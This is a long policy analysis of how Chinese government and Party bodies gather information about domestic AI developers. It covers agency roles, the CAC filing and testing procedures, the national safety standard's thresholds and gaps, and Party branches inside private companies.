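# How the Chinese state keeps visibility into its own AI developers

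## The kinds of knowledge at stake and the Chinese bodies that collect it

China has no single AI regulator. Several government and Communist Party bodies oversee the companies that build its large AI models, and each collects some information from them: test reports, ownership records, export paperwork, requests to buy chips. Even in a one-party state, having this many channels does not guarantee that the government knows its AI developers well. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on AI use that they can "monitor and steer at every level of their economy". That is what officials want, but it does not establish how much they know about a developer's models, plans and resources (their visibility, for short), or whether they know more than the American, British and European governments know about their own developers.

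Ten companies matter most. Five are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, came out of a research group at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Zhipu and its rival MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai, are both listed in Hong Kong. StepFun is also in Shanghai. The other five are large companies with established businesses in other areas. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao app, which had 168 million monthly users according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Berlin research institute MERICS. Tencent started in games and messaging, and Baidu in search. Huawei builds models and also sells the Ascend chips and cloud services that other developers use. Newcomers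 keep arriving. Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big names from other parts of the tech industry, comparable to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, that now build large models from scratch.

### Progress before release

A developer has a working model well before the public does. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release, and notes that a company could use a model internally without ever releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) documents companies' growing use of their models for AI research, which makes the delay matter more. A firm whose unreleased model speeds up work on its successor could pull ahead for months without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

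Chinese labs are automating parts of their AI development. Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (roughly, "three million sandboxes a day, 100,000 cards writing their own system"), a long survey published in October 2026, describes examples at three labs. At Zhipu, an agent running on the GLM-5.3 model took two weeks to build the software that serves a sister model to users on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, raising throughput to 3.2 times the starting level. Moonshot keeps an agent inside its training cluster. When a run goes wrong, the agent picks the best match among 26 stored recovery plans and rolls the run back, a job that used to get engineers up at night. DeepSeek's system creates about three million sandboxes a day, which are sealed environments where agents practise.

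Leiphone nonetheless concludes that no Chinese developer has yet dared to let AI rewrite a base model's weights, the numbers that training produces. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covers a five-level scale of self-improvement that Chinese university and company researchers published in September 2026. Most leading labs worldwide sit between levels one and two. The companies chose to make these facts public, and they can benefit financially from such announcements. Zhipu's shares rose 8.29% on the day of its news.

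Most AI rules apply only once a model is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies give the American regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. China's compulsory filing system has a similar limit. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian reviewed more than 6,000 filing records and found that the system covers services for the public, requires developers to finish a model before submitting it, and does not cover internal deployments.

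### Five kinds of knowledge

A government can know a lot about one aspect of a lab and almost nothing about another, so it helps to consider each kind of knowledge separately.

Product behaviour is what a released service does when people use it, such as what it refuses to discuss, what it makes up and whether it leaks data. This is the easiest knowledge to get, since any official with an account can try the product.

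Capabilities are what the underlying model can do when a skilled user pushes it, including things the product would normally refuse. The worrying ones are breaking into computer networks, helping to make a biological weapon and acting outside human control. Testing for them takes experts, time and preferably a copy of the model with its safeguards off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, anyone can run such tests, including the American government. Any advantage Beijing has over foreign governments in knowing a model's capabilities must therefore come from what it learns before release.

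Computing power means how many chips a developer owns or rents, and how it divides them among training, experiments and paying customers. It indicates fairly well what the developer can attempt next. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

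Internal use covers the unreleased models that staff work with, the tasks they give those models and the limits they set. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* singles out "privileged tasks", which include doing AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. Outsiders have had little information about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies test their internal models in the same way as the ones they release.

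The remaining kind of knowledge concerns a lab's people, money and plans: who works there, who owns it, who is trying to buy a stake and what it intends to build next. Some of this is public, so officials need no special powers to learn it. For example, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, told a results meeting in August 2026 that the company's next-generation model, GLM-6.0, would be "fully self-trained", and the company plans to put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising into that effort, Leiphone reported.

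A body that has one of these kinds of knowledge can't easily infer the others from it. A ministry that approves chip purchases could know exactly how many processors a company has without knowing what the company is training on them.

### Five questions, and the gap between asking and knowing

The same questions apply to every channel through which the state might learn something:

1. What does the state learn, out of the five kinds of knowledge?
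2. At what stage does it learn this: during training, during internal use, shortly before release or afterwards?
3. Which office receives the information, and does that office pass it on?
4. Does anyone check what the company has submitted?
5. Does the office employ people who can understand it?

The legal power to demand information does not guarantee that an agency will obtain it or read it. The agency may never use the power, or it may file the documents it receives unread. Companies may also stall. The government set up the National Data Administration in 2023 to build a national data market, and its early efforts to inventory companies' data reportedly met resistance, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the agencies on both sides of the planned US-China AI dialogue.

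DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk in December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers. Models in the lowest tier fall short of the strongest open-weight models in a given risk area, and those in the highest match or exceed the frontier. The risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An internal committee of at least seven members must approve any release of weights for models in the upper two tiers. For the highest tier, the company must also prepare traceable written records.

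The first two of the five questions have good answers for that policy, which covers dangerous capabilities and applies before the weights are released. The other three do not, because the committee draws its members from DeepSeek's own teams and can choose whether to invite outside experts, and Yicai Global mentions no state body at any step. So DeepSeek should soon hold files with much of what a government would want to know about its unreleased models. Chinese officials could presumably ask for those files, but whether anyone has asked or will ask is not public.

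### Who does what

The best public guide to the agencies is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Sheehan warns that turf wars inside the Chinese system are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. The right-hand column below goes further and infers from each body's job what it has a reason to collect. This is not evidence that the body has collected it.

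| Body | Main job in AI | Knowledge within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the binding rules; runs filing and testing before launch | Product behaviour, some capabilities |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses; sets standards and runs tests through its institutes | Capabilities, industrial uses |
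| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; steers computing and data projects | Computing power, plans |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on science; funds major projects | Research directions, plans |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Runs export controls | Technology and deals that cross the border |
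| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers intelligence; takes part in tests for cyber vulnerabilities | Hacking capabilities, possibly much else |
| Provincial and city governments | Subsidise, host and sometimes screen companies | People, money, local computing |

The CAC has the most regular contact with developers. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, and the Asia Society expects its AI threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly. Its background is a weakness, because it concentrated on political content for most of the past five years, according to Sheehan. It has broadened its focus over the last two years or so, and in September 2025 two bodies under it published a risk framework that includes loss of human control. However, the framework lists risks and does not provide test results. The safety benchmark that Chinese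 authorities began building in July 2026 also seems to start with familiar risks, since Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what it addresses.

The NDRC, the state planner, should be the office that combines this information, if any office does. China's leaders apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far the country had fallen behind, though they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group across the government but could not confirm it, and it is unclear how well the coordination works. The NDRC's planning role also gives it information about computing power. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how the state plans power stations and data centres together and has spread computing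 hubs across western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu. Planners can see a data centre's size and electricity supply, but not necessarily what a tenant runs inside it.

The lead role passed from MOST after 2017 to the CAC from 2020, with the NDRC rising after 2022, according to a July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Agencies tend to stay involved after losing the lead. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) went out under the names of eleven bodies, and MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) under the names of eight. The commerce and science ministries gained their own role in October 2026 with a registration procedure for some AI exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within a week, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in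 *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Local governments may know the companies best because they are nearby. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders, the Carnegie Endowment notes. But local officials also have an interest in making their AI industry look successful. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and many local governments cite the number of models on their territory as a sign of innovation, as Qian found. The reports these governments send to higher authorities are therefore probably too favourable.

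This division could scatter knowledge about a single model. Suppose a lab trains a model with unusual hacking skill on a new cluster. City officials and the NDRC know about the cluster. Months later, the CAC sees how the finished chatbot answers political questions. The MSS may or may not learn about the hacking skill. Only the company knows all of this, and the offices that each know a part answer to different leaders: Cai Qi for the CAC, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang for science and, formally, the NDRC, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing for MIIT. The Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", with agencies checking one another's authority. It finds no Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating frontier models and holds authority across the field; the institutes that can test models lack the power to act on what they find.

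Companies may widen the gaps. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the major labs side with the development-minded NDRC but depend on the CAC for permission to operate. This gives the labs a motive to be frank with the NDRC and careful with the CAC, though we can only guess whether they behave this way.

Fragmentation can also help the state, because a company that misleads one office runs the risk that another will contradict it. Party commissions sit above the ministries and can presumably obtain the ministries' information. The Asia Society finds much the same split between expertise and authority in Washington, so fragmentation alone does not put Beijing behind.

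### What outsiders can see

Most of what companies submit to Chinese agencies stays secret, so outsiders rely on rules, leaks, corporate records and officials' behavior. Each source supports a different kind of conclusion. Rules show what an agency may ask for. Corporate records can show that a state fund owns part of a company, but not what the fund's managers learn about the company.

Leaks are better evidence of what officials actually know, but they are easy to over-read. In July 2026, three people familiar with the talks described meetings between Chinese authorities and top tech firms about restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials were therefore discussing unreleased models with their developers, but they may not have seen test results or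 been able to name the models.

Public events have the same ambiguity. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that her field had begun to see a workable path to models that improve themselves. Some officials have therefore heard about self-improving AI from someone building it, but it is harder to say what they made of it.

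Direct conversation is also getting scarcer. Chinese tech firms refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress in the summer of 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Public evidence can therefore establish the minimum that Beijing knows more easily than the maximum. Even the minimum is uncertain for the MSS, because it would hide a good source inside a lab as carefully as it would hide the lack of one.

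## Filing algorithms and models with the internet regulator

The CAC learns about AI products mainly from documents that companies must submit. It has collected them since 2022, and its list of generative AI services alone now has more than 1,200 entries. The filing system began as a way to control news feeds, which still limits what officials learn from it about AI models.

### A registry for news feeds

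In the late 2010s, Party officials worried about Toutiao, a news app in which an algorithm chose each reader's stories. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how the bureaucracy turned that worry into rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC drafted in August 2021 and four agencies signed that December. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They require platforms to let staff intervene in trending topics, and they give users the right to switch recommendations off. After a public outcry over the treatment of delivery couriers, the drafters added protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The rules do not use the term "artificial intelligence".

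The same rules created the algorithm registry. Article 24 covers services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that officials seem to read broadly. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the service's form and field, the algorithm's type, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Under the original design, the CAC might not learn of an algorithm until after the public had started using it.

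The registry has a public side and a secret one. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the first thirty public entries, from August 2022, with screenshots in the user manual that companies can download before they file. The public entries contained almost nothing of use. The social media platform Weibo, for example, explained its "hot search" ranking as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Anyone could have guessed that. The manual showed that companies tell the CAC a good deal more:

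| Part of the filing | What the company enters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Six short descriptions, including the algorithm's fundamentals and how it operates | Anyone |
| Detailed attributes | The name of each open-source and self-built training dataset, the source of the data, and any use of biometric or other personal information | CAC |
| Security self-assessment | A report uploaded as a PDF | CAC |
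| Strategy; risks and prevention | Unknown, since the manual gives these headings without showing the pages | Probably the CAC only |

The list of datasets is probably the most informative part, because it shows officials what went into a model. The self-assessment could be anything from a thorough study to a few pages of assurances. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the registry gave the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, although some foreign observers had assumed it did.

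Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC had the staff to understand what it received. At one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was worth building from Beijing's point of view. Before it existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and even a limited record of who runs which algorithm helps them see where to ask for more information. The CAC later did ask for more, mainly about what chatbots say.

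### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

China issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made text, images, audio and video, on 25 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The rules took effect in January 2023 and extended the registry to a new group of companies. Article 19 requires a company to file if it offers a deep synthesis service to the public or supplies the technology behind someone else's service, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) explains. A model maker therefore can't stay out of the registry by selling only to app developers. Baidu filed its ERNIE model in both roles, once for its own app and website and once for products aimed at business customers. The CAC published the first batch of deep synthesis filings on 23 June 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*.

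Seven agencies then issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Three of the articles matter most here.

Under Article 2, the Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

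Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing created in 2022.

Article 19 of the Measures lets officials inspect providers. They can require a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and to supply technical help and data. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. This power goes further than any form on the CAC's website because officials can ask questions that the forms don't, but it applies only to services covered by the Measures.

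On paper, Article 17 only repeats the older rules, but the CAC built a second, much heavier procedure for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes the procedure based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in 2024. One lawyer explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The lawyers contradicted each other on several points, and the procedure was still changing at the time of the interviews.

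With a lighter track for apps, there are now three procedures, which English-language coverage often mixes up:

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Algorithms that recommend, rank, filter, schedule or generate, if they can influence the public | Public services that run on a company's own model, or on one it has substantially changed | Products that call an already filed model directly |
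| Handled by | CAC's online system | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Local CAC office |
| Officials look at | Mainly documents | Documents and the working product | Who runs the product, which model it uses and what it offers |

The line between registration and full filing is unclear. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, says that a company only needs to register if it writes prompts for a filed model or connects it to a document library. If the company retrains the model so much that it controls what is effectively a new one, it may have to go through the full filing. No public rule specifies how much retraining that takes. The lawyers suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things and who controls it.

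### One chatbot's route to approval

Take a start-up in Shanghai that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot in China.

The process begins with the algorithm filing, which is also the last stage for many algorithms. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a written undertaking, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this stage is relatively easy and largely a formality.

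A company with a public chatbot then has to complete the generative AI filing through the CAC's Shanghai office. It isn't clear whether the company applies or waits for officials to ask. The package includes a longer security self-assessment, the user service agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. To write the self-assessment, the company first has to test its data and model against a technical standard.

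The start-up then opens test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had handed this work to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. If the testers object to the chatbot's answers, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC has not published what it tests, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content would be central to the tests.

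The Shanghai office sends the file to the central CAC in Beijing. Some provincial offices may run their own tests, while others may only forward the papers. Once the central CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it on its WeChat account, and the central CAC later adds it to a national list. The start-up has to show the model's name and filing number prominently in its product.

Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months, though it varies widely. Beijing's city government has since said that one-on-one guidance for companies cut the average wait to two months. Its officials gave that figure at a press conference in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

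For those months, officials can use a product that the public can't, and the company can't launch it in China until they are satisfied. They see the product before release but only after training is over, and a test account shows them only the chatbot's answers. They do not get access to the weights, the training runs or the chip cluster. Bit Wise's sources also described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, much like its contact with ordinary online platforms. Officials may learn more from that contact than from the forms, but none of it is public.

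If another company builds a homework helper on the start-up's chatbot, that company deals only with its local office, which records who runs the helper and which filed model it calls. The state can use the registration to see how far a model has spread, but learns nothing more about the model itself.

### The standard behind the self-assessment

The numbers that a developer has to meet first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps the core numbers. It took effect as a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 1 November 2025.

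Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The main thresholds in the 2025 version are as follows:

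| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 terms, with weekly updates |
| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
| Choice of data sources | No source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type of data; at least 96% acceptable |
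| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the total for each type; at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software; at least 90% acceptable |
| Refusals | At least 300 questions from each refusal bank; at least 95% refused where the model should refuse, at most 5% where it should answer |

A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all will fail, because the bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

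Because these pass rates are averages, a chatbot could fail completely on one subject and still pass. If a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on subversion, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to all 25 and answers everything else acceptably scores 97.5%, far above the required 90%. The refusal test is only slightly stricter. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank are about subversion, a draw of 300 will include about 12, and a chatbot that wrongly answers all 12 but refuses the rest still passes with a refusal rate of 96%. Officials with a test account would probably notice a complete failure on subversion, but they might well miss one on trade secrets.

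The developer can run the whole assessment itself or hire an agency. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal side, though the legal representative may also sign for one of the other two. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud are listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard, along with universities and state technical institutes, so developers helped write the standard they are assessed against. Their involvement also gives the regulator access to more expertise than the story about ByteDance's metaphors suggests.

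The 2025 standard covers less of the information relevant to a frontier lab than the 2024 document did. The 2024 document called for companies to assess the supply chain of the chips used for training and for running the service, particularly whether supplies would last. Those assessments could have given the CAC a partial view of computing power. The 2025 standard omits this clause, along with a line that urged attention to long-term risks such as self-replicating AI and biological weapons, and it includes no tests for those risks.

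### What the growing list shows

The CAC publishes its totals, which have risen quickly:

| Date | Generative AI filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

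The newest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The August totals are those figures minus the notice's additions for September and October. The June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the April figures come from Zhu and Lü. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the filings for 2023 and 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the registrations for 2024.

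Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists 48 and 46 for January and February. Subtracting these from the April totals gives 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. This is consistent with the "over 700" filings in China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

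Qian's filing records, which run to November 2025 and cover both the generative AI list and the older deep synthesis records, show what officials can learn from such a list. Private companies lead in both building and deploying models. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom had three models and five models respectively, and the IT group Inspur had seven. Five provincial-level regions, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, account for more than 80% of the activity. The deep synthesis records also show what companies are trying to sell. For example, all four big tech companies offer virtual humans, which are popular with livestreaming businesses.

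The registry helps officials map the industry, but it is nearly useless for following the frontier because it lists families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry called "DeepSeek", and Alibaba's many Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi models are listed the same way. Qian found that new filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025, even though they kept releasing updated models. The total number of filings kept rising, partly because dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each one.

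The CAC's workload has also grown. It accepted 238 generative AI filings in 2024 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. If the average wait has fallen while the volume has more than doubled, the CAC has presumably hired more testers, found that companies come better prepared, or started to spend less time on each model. Only the last would mean that it learns less about each model, and the published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

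### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese tech regulation, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer need a licence before launch. Sheehan came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models." Bit Wise quotes both and tries to resolve the disagreement.

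Whether the regulator approves products or only registers companies affects how much officials know. Officials who have to decide whether a product may launch have a reason to try it, while those who only register companies can just file the papers.

The legal text supports Zhang. Article 17 describes a filing and does not mention permission, and the 2022 rules it refers to let companies file after launch. A company also cannot formally fail. If it does not satisfy the CAC, it changes its model and tries again, possibly for a long time. Since the government publishes only successful filings, outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. The Chinese tech outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed the filing. That figure does not necessarily show that the regime is strict, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have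 wanted to launch them.

Companies' experience supports Sheehan's view. Officials tested products before release, demanded changes and could keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing, so the procedure works as a licence regardless of its legal name. However, most of the evidence comes from interviews in spring 2024, and that August the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and lower its cost to companies.

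Sheehan's description fits a new public chatbot built on a company's own model better, at least as of 2024. Zhang's fits the algorithm filing and the registration of apps, which together make up most of the paperwork. Even the licence-like part applies mainly when a service first enters the market. Once a company has its filing number, it can replace the model behind the service several times before officials test it the same way again, if they ever do.

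### What the filing leaves out

The largest gap is internal use, which Article 2 of the Measures exempts as long as a lab doesn't offer the service to the public. Zhu and Lü read the rule as generally exempting ordinary businesses' AI tools for staff too. Many specialised services for a single corporate client also go unfiled, although Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes require filings for products meant only for businesses.

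Updates are nearly as large a gap. Article 17 requires companies to amend their filings, but few seem to do so. For September and October 2026, the CAC announced 133 new filings and one amended filing. Under the 2025 standard, companies should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update and keep the records, but the standard doesn't instruct them to send the records to anyone. An official who wanted to know how a developer's latest model differs from the one it filed two years ago would have to ask. Article 19 of the Measures would permit that request if the model was already running in a public service.

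Services for foreign users are also exempt from filing, because the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore launch abroad while it waits for approval at home. Export registration with the commerce authorities is a separate procedure with a different purpose.

The last gap is that, even when officials have a product to examine, none of the tests measures how well the model writes software, does research or works alone for a day. Of the 31 risks, 29 concern illegal or otherwise unacceptable content, and the other two concern wrong or useless answers. An official could therefore read a complete filing without learning whether the model was the best in China or a mediocre copy. A tester could find out a good deal from a test account, but that isn't part of the published procedure.

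### Checks and penalties for false filings

A company would be taking a risk if it lied to the CAC about what its chatbot says, since officials can question the chatbot themselves. Claims about training data are much harder to check. Under the standard, an assessor should sample the data and review contracts and collection records, but the assessor is usually the company itself or an agency it has hired. Officials can demand the underlying material under Article 19 of the Measures, but how often they have done so for a large model is not public.

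Recent enforcement has concentrated on companies that did not file at all. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. Zhu and Lü describe a company that had put a filed model's question-and-answer function into its own product and assumed it had no paperwork to do. Local officials ordered it to comply. By July the campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many products lacked a filing. Application registrations rose from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October, which suggests that the campaign prompted some companies to register.

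Under Article 33 of the 2022 rules, if a company obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material, the CAC or its provincial office cancels the filing and issues a warning or public criticism. In serious cases it can also suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The largest fine is a fifth of the smallest reward that Qian found cities paying for a successful filing. A company with millions of users would worry far more about losing its filing, but the CAC's regular notices list only new and amended filings, so they don't show how often filings are cancelled.

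## Communist Party organisations inside private AI firms

Many employees of technology companies are Communist Party members, and members at the same company are supposed to form a Party branch there. Through its members' work, a branch at an AI lab could know things that no CAC filing covers, including how the lab uses its unreleased models. It is much less clear whether branches pass this information on.

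### The legal basis

Article 30 of the Party's constitution, as amended in 2017, calls for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, whoever owns it. With more than 100 members the branch normally becomes a committee, and members at companies with fewer than three can form a joint branch with members at neighbouring companies. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, notes that some firms with enough members never form a branch, perhaps because they have no suitable secretary or because employees left their membership registered elsewhere. The Party has seldom punished such firms.

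The Company Law has mentioned Party organisations since it took effect in 1994. Article 18 of the 2023 version requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party activities, presumably things like a room and time for meetings. The article doesn't give the Party branch a vote on business decisions or a right to see the company's documents.

In 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued a further document on private business, which made private companies a core target of the "united front", the Party's effort to bring groups outside its ranks into line with its goals. It also encouraged entrepreneurs to study Xi Jinping's political thought. The document was mainly about loyalty, and a company can be loyal without telling officials much about its research.

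### What a branch does and who runs it

Party organisations have far more power in state-owned companies than in private ones. The board of a state-owned company has to take major questions to the Party organisation before deciding them, and its chair also serves as Party secretary. At China Telecom, which builds its own AI models, the Party organisation should therefore hear about any major plan before the board votes on it.

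None of this applies to private companies. 2012 guidance suggests only that they invite the Party secretary to important meetings. Employees who are Party members normally elect the secretary, but a 2000 rule lets higher Party bodies send or name one if the conditions for an election "are not ready".

The Party secretary is usually a senior manager. According to official figures that Ma cites, senior managers held the post in 76.7% of the 722 internet companies that cyberspace offices had classed as important by 2021. A senior manager has good access to information but also a reason to protect the company. If a lab's vice-president is also its Party secretary, officials hear about the lab from one of the people they would want to check on.

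Much of the Party organisations' work is routine. In the city of Zibo, a July 2026 campaign for internet companies opened with a film-based lesson on Party history, talks by model Party organisations and a charity drive for people working outdoors in the heat, according to 齐点淄博's *汇聚互联网企业之力E心向党* (2026), a local news report.

Ma argues that branches have gained influence since Xi took power in 2012, including over who gets key managerial and technical jobs. At an AI lab, a branch that helped choose the head of a training team would have a well-placed contact. The evidence is thin, though. Ma points out that 46% of senior managers at the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment were Party members, but they may have joined the Party long before joining the company.

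### Four companies in Guangdong

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a study published in 2026. In September 2023, its researchers interviewed managers at four private companies in Guangdong, toured their offices and compared what they heard with company documents. They found a Party organisation at all four, but its weight varied a lot:

| Company | Staff | Party members | Who leads the Party organisation | What it does |
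|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTE, electronics | 6,000 | About 1,700 | Chief strategic resources officer | Shapes company culture and staff welfare; has a branch in each of 15 business units |
| NetEase, games and internet services | 30,000 | 1,331 | One of twelve vice-presidents | Guides checks on news content; no say in business decisions, according to a company director |
| Lion TCR, biotechnology | About 180 | Not given | Nobody from top management | Serves a "symbolic function", according to the chief executive |
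| Haoyuan, tourism | 550 | 66 | Director of arts and decorations, also a vice-president | Runs study sessions and events |

At CVTE and NetEase, Party committee members have Party duties that match their company jobs. The human resources manager handles Party membership, for example, and CVTE's head of risk control handles Party discipline. No board member or chief executive sits on either committee. The researchers do not mention a head of research on either, so the committees seem better placed to know about staff, publicity and internal discipline than about technical work. The Party branches in CVTE's business units might know more about technical work.

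NetEase is the closest match to a large AI developer. Around the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by the company's Party committee checked its news content and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. Content is also the main subject of the CAC's filing tests.

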